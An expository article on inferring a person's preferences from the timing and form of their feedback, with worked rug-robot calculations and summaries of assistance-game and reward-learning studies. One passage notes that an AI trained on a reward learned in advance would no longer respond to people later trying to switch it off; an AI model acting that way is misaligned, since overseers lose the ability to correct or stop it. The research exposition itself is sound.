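# Inferring a person's preferences from the timing and form of their feedback

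## The inference problem and the different meanings of "when"

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what the person does. It comes up whenever one agent, called the assistant, acts on another's behalf without direct access to the other's aims. The assistant might be a robot carrying things through a house, a program sorting a mailbox, or a language model editing someone's code. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an email client. The client cannot observe whether its user puts urgent work ahead of messages from friends, so it has to infer this from the user's actions and then decide what to sort or which reply to suggest.

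At each step of these tasks, the world is in some state, somebody acts, and the state changes. The whole sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. A reward is a number for how good a trajectory, or one step of it, is for the person. It depends on the person's preferences, written θ, which the assistant cannot see. The assistant holds a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and revises it as feedback comes in.

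Feedback here includes the answer to a direct question, but also a shove, a press of the off switch or an edit, even if the person didn't mean it as a message. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) even counts shoes lined up neatly at the entrance. Somebody made the effort to arrange them, so a robot can learn something from them about what the household wants.

The revision follows Bayes' rule. The distribution before the feedback is the prior. The likelihood is the probability that the person would give exactly this feedback if θ had a certain value. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, which then serves as the prior for the next piece of feedback. With only two hypotheses about θ it is easier to work in odds:

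posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the feedback is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the person is equally likely to give the feedback under either hypothesis, the ratio is 1, and even emphatic feedback doesn't help the assistant tell which hypothesis is true.

Most of the difficulty sits in the likelihood, because it requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability that a person picks option c is

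P(c | θ) = exp(β × r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′, θ))

where r(c, θ) is the reward of the trajectory that option c leads to, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked. (Which options to count, the choice set, and how to translate an option such as pressing "off" into a trajectory, the grounding, are modelling decisions of their own.) The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the better option wins. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows without limit the person never picks anything but the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on θ. Jeon and colleagues offer one justification for the formula. Suppose all one knows is that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds the least further information to that (it has maximum entropy), and a wider margin gives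 a smaller β.

### A robot and a rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their survey with a robot crossing a grid that contains a rug. A simplified version is small enough to work out by hand.

The robot has a planned route of six steps. Steps one and two cross bare floor, steps three and four cross a rug, step five is floor again, and step six reaches a goal worth 2. Floor steps don't change the route's value, and each rug step lowers it by w, so the whole route is worth 2 − 2w. The unknown preference w is either 3 (the person minds) or 0 (the person does not). The assistant starts with even odds on the two values and assumes β = 1.

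Before the robot moves, somebody offers the person a choice between this route and a detour that avoids the rug. The detour is worth 1 to either kind of person. The person picks the detour.

| | Minds the rug (w = 3) | Does not mind (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the rug route | −4 | 2 |
| Reward of the detour | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of picking the detour | 0.993 | 0.269 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.993 / 0.269, or about 3.7. Even odds become 3.7 to 1, and the posterior probability that the person minds is 0.79. It isn't higher, even though someone who minds would take the detour 99 times in 100, because people who don't mind the rug also take it more than a quarter of the time. The detour loses them only 1, and mistakes of that size are common at β = 1. Choosing the rug route would have been much stronger evidence. The probabilities would have been 0.007 and 0.731, a ratio of about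 109 to 1 in favor of not minding, and the posterior for "minds" would have dropped below 0.01.

The assumed β matters about as much as the answer. The same detour has a likelihood ratio of about 149 at β = 5, but only about 2.4 at β = 0.5. A higher β is not always better for learning, however. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) simulated a person demonstrating a navigation task to teach a robot, and varied how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrations to be. The robot did best at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many different preferences predicted the same trajectory, so the demonstration could not separate them.

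The same effect appears in the rug example if w may also be 0.6. The detour is still slightly better (1 against 0.8), so a perfectly rational person picks it with certainty whether w is 0.6 or 3. At β = 1, the probabilities of picking it are 0.55 and 0.99 respectively, so the assistant can begin to tell the two values of w apart.

Each new piece of evidence calls for the same multiplication. A second detour on another day would bring the odds to about 13.6 to 1, provided the person chose it afresh rather than repeating the first out of habit. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) use this method in a folder-navigation assistant, among other tests. After each user action, the assistant multiplies the probability of every candidate goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have acted that way in that state, then rescales the results.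 It starts with the Boltzmann formula and adjusts it as it sees more of a particular user's habits, which seems sensible because the formula is at best a first guess about any one person.

The example is artificial in that somebody else loaded the six-step plan into the robot. A robot that planned for itself from even odds would never start across the rug, because the average penalty for a rug step is 1.5, which makes the route worth −1, compared with 1 for the detour. Laboratory studies often have the same arrangement. It simplifies the inference because the plan itself carries no information about θ, so whatever the assistant learns comes from the person.

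### Five meanings of "when"

The detour example did not depend on timing. But most feedback arrives while something is happening, and "when" can then refer to several things, each of which needs its own likelihood.

It can mean the point in the task. Suppose the person does nothing until the robot has taken its first step onto the rug and then stops it. The stop is evidence, and so is the step at which it comes, because a person who disliked something else would probably have stopped the robot somewhere else. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, apply this idea to people who grab a robot's gripper and guide it by hand. They train a model to predict, for a given trajectory and a candidate goal, the probability that the person has intervened by each time step. The difference between consecutive steps is the probability of an intervention at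 exactly that step. With all goals equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | moment, trajectory) ∝ P(moment | goal, trajectory)

How useful the information is also depends on when in the task it arrives. Fern and colleagues prove that choosing the assistant's best actions is, in the worst case, computationally intractable (PSPACE-complete). Their proof relies on a user whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the episode is over. They call such cases pathological and expect most users to reveal their goals early.

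Reaction delay is the time between an event and the person's signal about it. A person might see the robot roll onto the rug at step three but press the "bad" button at step five, when the robot is on bare floor. An assistant that attaches the signal to the current step will conclude that the floor is the problem. The assistant can't separate the delay from the time of the event using the signal alone, because it observes only their sum.

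Response time is measured from a different starting point, the moment the person first sees the options. In the rug example, the detour's reward is 5 higher than the rug route's for someone who minds, and 1 lower for someone who doesn't. People tend to decide faster when the gap in reward is larger, so a quick choice of the detour is stronger evidence of minding than a slow one. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a certain kind of learning system cannot adapt to every new person's reward if it sees only which of two answers people preferred. Adding response times removes this limitation under a standard model of decisions, in which a noisy tally drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap in reward.

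The meaning of feedback also depends on whether the person has seen the consequences. Suppose someone approves the rug route in the morning and finds muddy wheel tracks in the afternoon. The approval was decent evidence of what they expected, but poor evidence of how they feel about muddy tracks. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study an extreme version, in which the person starts without knowing the reward of any option and learns by trying them, while the robot sees which options the person tries but not the rewards. A model of noisily optimal choice can fail here, because early choices are partly experiments. Chan and colleagues also found that a person who does better than another alone may do worse with the robot's help, because the other person's strategy can make the rewards they observed easier for the robot to infer.

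Last, feedback can come before or after the assistant acts. A person who stops the robot is reacting to one particular plan, while a person who walks around the rug before the robot has started chose among all the ways through the room, and may have walked that way for the robot's benefit. The order also affects how the assistant should act. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an assistant that must act before it learns the true reward. Until then, it does best by balancing expected reward against its ability to serve whichever reward turns out to be right. For the rug robot, that could mean waiting at step two.

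### Assistance games

The standard model for this kind of interaction is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in one environment for the same reward, which only the person knows. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) define it in *AssistanceZero*, the starting state and a reward parameter θ are drawn from a known distribution, and only the person sees θ. At every step both choose an action, both receive a reward that depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and the world moves to its next state. The assistant may use the whole history to choose its action, since everything the person has done so far is potential evidence about θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that if the assistant also knew θ, the game would reduce to ordinary planning by a single agent that controls both players.

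The simpler alternative is to learn a reward first and act on it later. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes an ambitious version that people once discussed, which was to infer a reward function for human values from a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it. In a plan of this kind, the person's behaviour no longer affects the reward once the second stage begins, even if they later try to switch the AI off.

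In an assistance game, the person's actions provide evidence for as long as the person and the assistant are working. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helps players build houses in the video game Minecraft. When it makes the walls too tall and the player breaks a single block, the assistant infers the right height and removes the other surplus blocks. Breaking the block both fixes part of the wall and gives the assistant evidence about θ. The person therefore has a reason to act informatively, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the model's other name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, to that incentive.

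But this contrast is one of degree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same framework to model a robot that learns first and acts later. Their game has a learning phase, in which the human and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone.

Most of the ideas used in assistance games predate them. Stuart Russell wrote about inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of a reward function from observed behaviour, in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell defined it in 2000. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir combined Boltzmann-rational choice with an explicit prior over rewards. In the same year, Fern and colleagues presented an assistant for users with hidden goals, which models the user as part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player with a reason to teach. *Multi-Principal Assistance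 Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) uses "assistance games" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games" as two names for the same thing.

For years, assistance games could be solved only when θ had around ten possible values or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version that the two players repeat many times. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10^400 possible houses, so nobody can list every hypothesis and apply Bayes' rule to each, as was possible with the rug. Their assistant instead plans using a neural network's predictions of rewards and the person's next actions. With a simulated player, it cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158 per house and raised the completed share of the house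 from about 71 to 80 percent.

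## What each form of feedback can reveal

A comparison of two routes fits the Boltzmann formula directly, because the person picks between two trajectories and each has a reward. Most other feedback, such as a shove, a word of praise or a clean carpet, isn't a trajectory, so it has no reward to put into the formula. Jeon and colleagues handle all of these signals by specifying what else the person could have done (the choice set) and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to (the grounding). Any signal can then be treated as a choice among trajectories.

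Sometimes the choice set is explicit, as when a screen shows two routes and the person clicks on one. More often it is implicit, and the robot's designer has to guess it and may guess wrong. Implicit sets are useful because nobody could list every route through a house for a person to inspect, but someone who demonstrates a route has, in a sense, searched among them.

| Form | What the person chose from | Behaviour each option stands for | What a perfectly rational choice implies |
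|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself | The chosen trajectory is at least as good as the other |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself | The demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as all the rest |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent to pass through the new point | The bent path is at least as good as the result of any other push |
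| Praise or blame | "Good" and "bad" | The robot's trajectory for "good", the one the person expected for "bad" | After praise, the robot's trajectory is at least as good as the expected one |
| State of the world on arrival | Every state the household could have brought about | The possible pasts that end in that state | Those pasts are on average at least as good as the pasts behind any other state |

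The right-hand column gives the limit of very large β.

### From a signal to a trajectory

A comparison yields a single inequality. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as rug steps, dirt and reaching the goal, the inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half, and the robot keeps the half in which the chosen trajectory has the higher reward. When both trajectories end at the goal, the comparison gives no information about the goal's value. A demonstration yields an inequality for every alternative trajectory. In the grid that Jeon and colleagues use, one demonstrated route around the rug rules out rewards that favour the rug. It also rules out rewards that make the goal bad, because some alternatives never reach the goal, and rewards that favour a dirty rug, because some alternatives graze the rug's edge.

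Corrections take more interpretation. Suppose a robot is following a planned path and somebody pushes its arm sideways at time t. The momentary push stands for a whole path, the one closest to the original plan among those that keep its two ends and pass through the new point at time t. That path depends on how closeness is measured. If each moment is measured separately, only the pushed point moves and the path gets a spike. If the measure penalises differences in displacement between neighbouring moments, the surrounding points move too. On a six-step path, a 12-centimetre push after step three then shifts the points after steps two and four by 8 centimetres, and those after steps one and five by 4.

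The robot therefore treats the push as a preference for the entire bulge, including parts the person never touched. If they only wanted the arm to clear a cup at step three, the rest of the bulge comes from the grounding rather than from their preferences. Since every bent path ends where the original plan did, a correction provides no evidence about the goal.

Praise and blame look like the simplest feedback there is, a +1 or a −1 that a robot could add to its score. But people reward and punish relative to what they expected, according to experiments that Jeon and colleagues cite, and this changes the inference a lot. Suppose the robot from the rug example takes the rug route and the person praises it. If they had expected the detour, the praise amounts to choosing the rug route over the detour, which is evidence of about 109 to 1 that they don't mind the rug. Now suppose they had expected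 the robot to knock over a lamp, an outcome worth −10 to anybody. Even someone who minds the rug would praise the robot more than 99 times in 100, and the praise tells the robot next to nothing. The robot usually can't see which expectation the person had. (It also has to work out which step the praise refers to, which depends on the reaction delay.)

The state of a house before the robot arrives is also evidence of people's preferences. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed this in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In their example, a paved path and a carpet both lead to the goal, and the carpet is pristine. People must have walked around the carpet, though the robot never saw them do so.

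This kind of evidence can become strong quickly. Suppose the household crossed the room three times before the robot came, choosing a route afresh each time, and that any crossing of the rug would have left a mark. The probability of finding the rug clean is 0.993³, or about 0.98, if they mind crossing it, and 0.269³, or about 0.02, if they don't. The likelihood ratio is about 50, compared with 3.7 for one observed detour. But this ratio depends on there having been three crossings. If the family moved in this morning and hasn't crossed the room yet, the rug would be clean whether or not they mind crossing it. So the robot needs an assumption about how long people have been acting in the room, which it can't infer from the rug.

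Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state, as in this calculation. Jeon and colleagues use a similar but not equivalent method. They average the rewards of those pasts and put the average into the Boltzmann formula, which treats the clean rug as a choice from a set of possible states.

Language fits the same scheme, because the instructions a person chose not to give also help reveal what they want. A robot told "do not go into the water" can obey by standing still all day or by following any other dry trajectory, and the literal instruction doesn't favor any of these. But a person who wanted the robot to stay where it was would probably have told it to. Once the choice set includes that instruction, the robot can infer that it should go somewhere.

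### Combining signals

A household robot will receive several of these signals over time. If they are conditionally independent given the person's preferences, their likelihoods multiply, each with its own choice set, grounding and β:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | θ) = P(c₁ | θ) × P(c₂ | θ) × … × P(cₙ | θ)

The clean rug and one observed detour together give odds of about 186 to 1 that the person minds the rug.

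Conditional independence means that once θ is known, one signal doesn't help predict the next. This is a strong assumption, because a single mistaken belief can produce several signals. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the rug is wet this morning. They pick the detour, push the robot away from the rug and scold it for getting close. A robot that multiplies the three likelihood ratios treats that one belief as three independent pieces of evidence about θ.

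Jeon and colleagues illustrate how forms of feedback can be combined, using a robot arm that must trade off efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. They start with 1,371 candidate weightings of the three. A designer writes down a reward that produces good paths in two training scenes. The robot treats this reward only as evidence that the true reward favours the same paths in those scenes. Many candidates remain, and some of them produce bad paths in two new scenes. The person then improves one path by hand and answers one comparison. After that, every remaining candidate produces the right path in all four scenes.

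When several forms of feedback are available, the person also chooses which one to use. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and treat it as evidence in its own right. In their model, the person first picks a form of feedback, with a probability that depends on how good the resulting behaviour would be, and then picks an option within that form. The first stage has its own rationality coefficient, β₀.

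Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug, and the person can either press "off" or steer it. Pressing "off" leaves the robot on bare floor with a total of 0, while steering puts it on a path that still crosses one rug tile before the goal, for a total of 2 − w. Someone who minds the rug (w = 3) compares 0 with −1, and at β₀ = 1 presses "off" with probability 0.73. Someone who doesn't mind it (w = 0) compares 0 with 2, and presses "off" with probability 0.12. Pressing "off" when steering was possible is therefore evidence of about 6 to 1 that the person minds the rug.

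Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid with lava, where a person could correct the robot's path or press "off". When every available correction led through lava and the person pressed "off", a robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that looked only at the "off". In a second layout, a correction was the better option, and the robot inferred from the unused off button that reaching the goal was important. In both layouts, the robot that considered the rejected option made better decisions in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀.

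People may choose a form of feedback simply because it is easy. Pressing an off button takes less effort than pushing a heavy arm, and the model doesn't account for effort, though Jeon and colleagues note that it could. They also tested the effect of giving the robot the wrong β₀. The robot's beliefs ended up far from the correct ones when the simulated person chose between forms of feedback at random and the robot assumed otherwise, but a wrong β₀ did little harm when the person chose with even moderate care. The researchers therefore suggest dropping the meta-choice for people who seem bad at choosing a form of feedback.

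### What no amount of data can settle

All of this concerns how fast the robot learns, but the form of feedback can also limit what it can ever learn. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which rewards remain indistinguishable even with infinite data of a given form.

In a small example with the rug, reward A subtracts 3 for each step onto a rug tile. Reward B subtracts 6 for the step onto the first tile and gives 3 back for stepping off it in any direction. It still subtracts 3 for the step onto the second tile, so moving from the first tile to the second adds up to 0. The complete rug route, with its goal worth 2, totals −4 under both rewards, and the detour totals 1 under both. A route that touches the first tile and turns back also loses the same 3 under each. Since the choice probabilities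 depend only on these totals, the two rewards predict identical choices at every β, and neither demonstrations nor any number of comparisons between complete routes can separate them.

The general form of this trick is called potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward of each step from s to s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

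Here a is the action and γ is a discount factor for later rewards, which is 1 in the rug example. The first tile has potential −3 and all other states have potential 0. The additions cancel along a complete route.

This ambiguity is harmless for a robot that only needs to act well, because potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know which moment the person objects to, since that moment differs between A and B. Asking the person to compare pieces of a trajectory resolves the ambiguity. For example, they could compare the single step onto the first tile, worth −3 under A and −6 under B, with doing nothing, worth 0 under both. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of arbitrary fragments, answered with Boltzmann noise, determine the reward of every step that can physically happen.

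Demonstrations also fail to distinguish some preferences when outcomes are random. Suppose that crossing the rug leaves mud half the time. One person loses 6 if there is mud and nothing if there isn't, and another loses 3 either way. Both lose 3 on average, so they choose the same routes however many demonstrations they give. Comparing just two finished crossings, one muddy and one clean, would reveal the difference, because the first person strongly prefers the clean one and the second is indifferent. The difference matters a lot when the robot moves to a house with dry floors, where the first person doesn't mind a crossing at all and the second still loses 3. Skalse and colleagues show that for a large class of data sources, including demonstrations, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. They point out that this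 result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of a step as well as with the action.

Mistakes help here, as they did in separating w = 0.6 from w = 3. With enough repeated comparisons, their frequency reveals both which trajectory is better and the size of the gap in reward. Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also relies on knowing β, because only the product of β and the reward enters the formula. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a robot that doesn't know β can't tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

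Combining forms of feedback reduces the ambiguity only if each form resolves something the others don't. Within a single environment, most of the forms that Skalse and colleagues examined leave similar ambiguities. The researchers expect to learn more by observing the same person in several environments. Their results all describe the best case, in which data is unlimited and the person behaves exactly as the model assumes.

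### Options the person never had

The model can be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the person walked across the rug because the door to the detour was locked. A robot that assumes the detour was available would calculate a likelihood ratio of 109 to 1 in favor of the person not minding the rug. The correct ratio is 1, because anybody would have crossed the rug.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a larger, cheaper one. A robot that thinks they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

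Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from assuming the wrong choice set in four grids with lava, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 2. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the robot updated its beliefs as if the person had chosen from a different set. The robot's regret was the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. They drew six pairs of choice sets per grid for each kind of mismatch.

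The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the robot usually behaved no worse. Average regret depended mainly on whether the person could give the best demonstration. If they could, it was within 0.04 of zero. If they couldn't but the robot assumed they could, average regret was 0.23 as long as the robot's set of possible demonstrations included all the person's actual options. If the set was also missing some of those options, the average rose to 2.06, about as much as the goal was worth, and the worst case was 24.7.

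These disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one of the examples, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picked the slightly better one. The robot's set left out the worse route and included shorter routes with less lava, which the person couldn't have taken. The person therefore seemed to have passed up better routes, and the robot concluded that they liked long routes and lava.

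A realistic bias can also mislead the robot. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to take "goal" to mean the place where one stops. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and the routes it considered included one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person demonstrated a route that crossed some lava, and the robot drew the wrong conclusion from their not choosing the lava-free route, resulting in a regret of 0.67.

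Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to err towards a large choice set, because a set that contains all of the person's real options can't produce the complete reversal if the person had at least two. That seems right, but extra options can also cause errors, as in the locked door example, where the robot's set included an option the person didn't have. The experiments were also small and used choice sets drawn mostly at random, but people don't overlook options at random.

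### One β or several

Demonstrating a task with a clumsy joystick is harder than picking the better of two videos, so the same β is unlikely to describe both. Yet researchers often set β to 1, or to some other constant, for every form of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested how much this choice matters for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

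The robot estimates β in a calibration phase. The person is given a known reward and gives feedback as if that reward were their own, and the robot picks the β that makes this feedback most probable. The simulations used four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. The robot then inferred an unknown reward from another five pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was very noisy, the robot with the fitted β did much better than one with β fixed at 1, and about as well as one given the true value.

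Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. In the rug example, suppose someone who doesn't mind the rug picks the detour by mistake. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 ends up with a probability of 0.71 that they mind. A robot that assumes β = 5 ends up with 0.993 and will need a lot of contrary evidence to recover. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. After an optimal choice, the true reward remains one of the best explanations at any assumed β. They therefore advise erring on the low side.

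But guessing too low a β can also cause problems when the robot decides which feedback to request. In one simulation, the person was very good at comparisons (β = 10) and very bad at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both types of feedback underrated the comparisons and chose its requests badly.

Real people are biased as well as noisy, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were short-sighted, focused on the most intense moment of an experience, or overrated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and the focus on intense moments, but not with optimism. A robot given the exact bias often did far better than one with a well-fitted β, so β can account for only part of people's deviation from the model.

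They then ran a study in which seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which of the two to request. Seven people is a very small sample, and the calibration phase requires participants to act on preferences they don't have, which may be hard to arrange outside a laboratory.

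### Which form to ask for

A robot that can choose its questions should ask for the form of feedback it expects to narrow its beliefs the most. Jeon and colleagues tried this on eight grids, four for learning and four for testing, in which the unknown reward was a weighting of three colours. The robot made ten requests, and they averaged the results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards quickly at first, but their effect then levelled off. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed the possibilities further. A robot that could use both asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later, and it ended with lower regret than one that had only demonstrations. Other researchers had already chosen this order by hand, for instance in work on robots and Atari games.

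In that experiment, however, every answer was a hard constraint, which amounts to assuming that people never make mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues varied β and found that the order can flip. Demonstrations were the most informative form at high β, when the person was highly rational, but comparisons were better at low β, even though both forms had the same β. This happens because the choice sets differ in size. Someone giving a demonstration can choose any trajectory, so a noisy person often lands on one that is about equally likely under every hypothesis. In a comparison, the robot picks the two options and can leave out uninformative ones. Starting with demonstrations therefore makes sense for people who are good at giving them.

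Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested more forms on harder tasks. Their ten environments were six simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, a robot arm and three driving tasks. They used programs to generate six forms of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description here is a score for a cluster of similar situations and actions, such as "being in this position and doing this is worth so much". For each form they used 10,000 clusters or 10,000 trajectory segments of up to 50 steps, and repeated this for five datasets. They trained a neural network to predict reward from each form separately, then trained an agent on the predicted reward.

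Comparisons are the standard form of feedback in this field, but other forms matched or beat them in several environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did better in the swimming task. In three environments, some of the forms produced agents as good as the experts that supplied the demonstrations. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, descriptions still worked well, while the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward. However, comparisons remained relatively useful when there was little feedback.

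Descriptions probably succeeded partly because they were simulated. The program computed each description by averaging the true reward over a cluster, so the network received something close to the true reward, one situation at a time. A person would have to produce 10,000 such scores, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them would be difficult. The demonstrations also had a different choice set from the one in the table. The network learned only that each demonstration was better than a stretch of random behaviour, which is a much weaker claim than that it was the best possible trajectory. Comparing the demonstrations with random behaviour worked better than comparing them with mediocre attempts.

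Agents' performance was hard to predict from how closely the learned reward matched the true one. In the task with a humanoid body, agents came close to expert level on rewards that correlated only weakly with the true reward, particularly rewards learned from demonstrations. With a four-legged body, the correlation was high but the agents still fell short of expert level. This fits the point about potential shaping, that quite different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, though it may also reflect quirks of the training.

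Metz and colleagues also combined the six forms, either by averaging their predicted rewards or by giving more weight to the more certain predictions. For one of the running bodies, the combination matched the best single form. For one of the walking bodies, it did no better than the average form, and sometimes worse. In preliminary runs on a running task, combining two forms worked better than using either alone, as long as neither was corrections, which had performed worst alone. These results don't test the multiplication rule, which multiplies likelihoods instead of averaging predicted rewards and automatically gives less weight to a form with a low β.

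## What a stop or the absence of a reaction reveals

An off button gives a person two options at every moment, to press it or to do nothing. Jeon and colleagues translate both into trajectories. Doing nothing stands for the whole route the robot was going to take. Pressing "off" at time t stands for the same route up to t, after which the robot stays where it is until the task's time runs out. Silence when the person could have reacted is therefore also a choice the robot can learn from.

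The two trajectories are identical up to t. If rewards add up over steps, the total for each is the reward of the steps already taken, R_past, plus the reward of what comes next, which is R_stop or R_go. The Boltzmann formula gives

P(off | θ) = exp(β(R_past + R_stop)) / [exp(β(R_past + R_stop)) + exp(β(R_past + R_go))]

Every term contains the factor exp(β × R_past), so it cancels:

P(off | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(R_go − R_stop)))

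In this model, the probability that a person presses "off" now doesn't depend on how much they disliked the steps already taken, so a stop is evidence only about what lay ahead. This requires rewards that add up across steps, so that the rewards from earlier steps cancel when the person compares stopping with continuing. If the person instead judges a route by its worst moment, the earlier steps still matter, because continuing makes the route worse only if a remaining step is worse than all the earlier ones.

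### Stops and silence on the rug

Suppose the robot from the rug example has taken its two steps on bare floor and is about to roll onto the rug. The rest of its route is worth 2 − 2w, and stopping is worth 0. At β = 1, someone who minds the rug compares −4 with 0 and presses "off" with probability 0.982. Someone who doesn't mind compares 2 with 0 and presses it with probability 0.119. The likelihood ratio for a press is 8.2, which raises the robot's probability that the person minds from 0.5 to 0.89.

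This is stronger evidence than the 3.7 from choosing the detour, because someone who doesn't mind the rug loses 2 by stopping mistakenly and only 1 by choosing the detour mistakenly.

Silence at the same moment is even stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.018 if the person minds and 0.881 if they don't, a ratio of about 0.02, which lowers the probability that they mind to 0.02.

It would be a mistake to count this evidence at every step. Before step one, after step one and after step two, the person faces the same remaining rewards. A robot that treated three silences as separate choices would multiply three ratios of 0.02 and arrive at odds of more than 100,000 to 1 that the person doesn't mind the rug. But someone who minds can let the robot roll across bare floor and still stop it in time. The two-option choice set leaves out the possibility of stopping later, so the robot should draw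 its conclusion only from the last moment at which a stop would have kept it off the rug. (Models of the moment of intervention deal with this by giving each possible moment its own probability.)

The calculation also assumes that the person is watching. Suppose they look at the robot only half the time, whether or not they mind the rug. This halves both probabilities of a stop, to 0.491 and 0.060, so their ratio is still 8.2. Silence now has probability 0.509 if they mind and 0.940 if they don't, because they may have been looking elsewhere. After silence, the probability that they mind falls only to 0.35, instead of 0.02. If they look one time in ten, it falls only to 0.48, so the robot learns almost nothing from silence.

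An assistant that doesn't know how attentive someone is can still learn from their stops, but it should be careful about inferring preferences from their silence. Laboratory studies can hide this problem. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), which used people's facial reactions to teach an agent, acknowledges that its participants kept their attention on the agent, whereas people in ordinary settings are often busy with their own tasks.

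Attention may also depend on preferences, which would change the ratio for a stop too. If people who mind the rug always watch the robot and the others watch half the time, a stop has a ratio of about 16.

### A stop that comes too late

Now suppose nobody reacts until the robot has crossed both rug tiles. After step four, the person shouts and hits the button.

The rest of the route, one floor step and the goal, is worth 2 to either kind of person. If the person intends to lift the robot off the rug at once, stopping is worth 0 to either kind. The damage already done to the rug cancels because it is the same whether the robot stops or continues. Both kinds of person would therefore press "off" with probability 0.119, and the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly 1.

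With the grounding that Jeon and colleagues use, the result is worse. The robot stays on the rug for the two remaining steps, and if each of these costs w as well, stopping is worth −6 to someone who minds and 0 to someone who doesn't. The probabilities of a stop are then 0.0003 and 0.119, a ratio of 0.003. The robot becomes more than 99 percent sure that the person doesn't mind the rug, because someone who minded would be very unlikely to leave it standing there.

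| When the person stops the robot | Still ahead on the planned route | Ratio for "minds" if they lift it away | Ratio for "minds" if it stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step two | Two rug steps, floor, goal | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| After step three | One rug step, floor, goal | 6.1 | 0.003 |
| After step four | Floor, goal | 1 | 0.003 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is wrong. One reason is that, under the grounding, the robot stands on the rug until the task's time is up, whereas someone who hits an off button in alarm usually expects to deal with the robot right away. But correcting the grounding only brings the ratio back to 1, and most observers would say the shout was evidence that the person minded.

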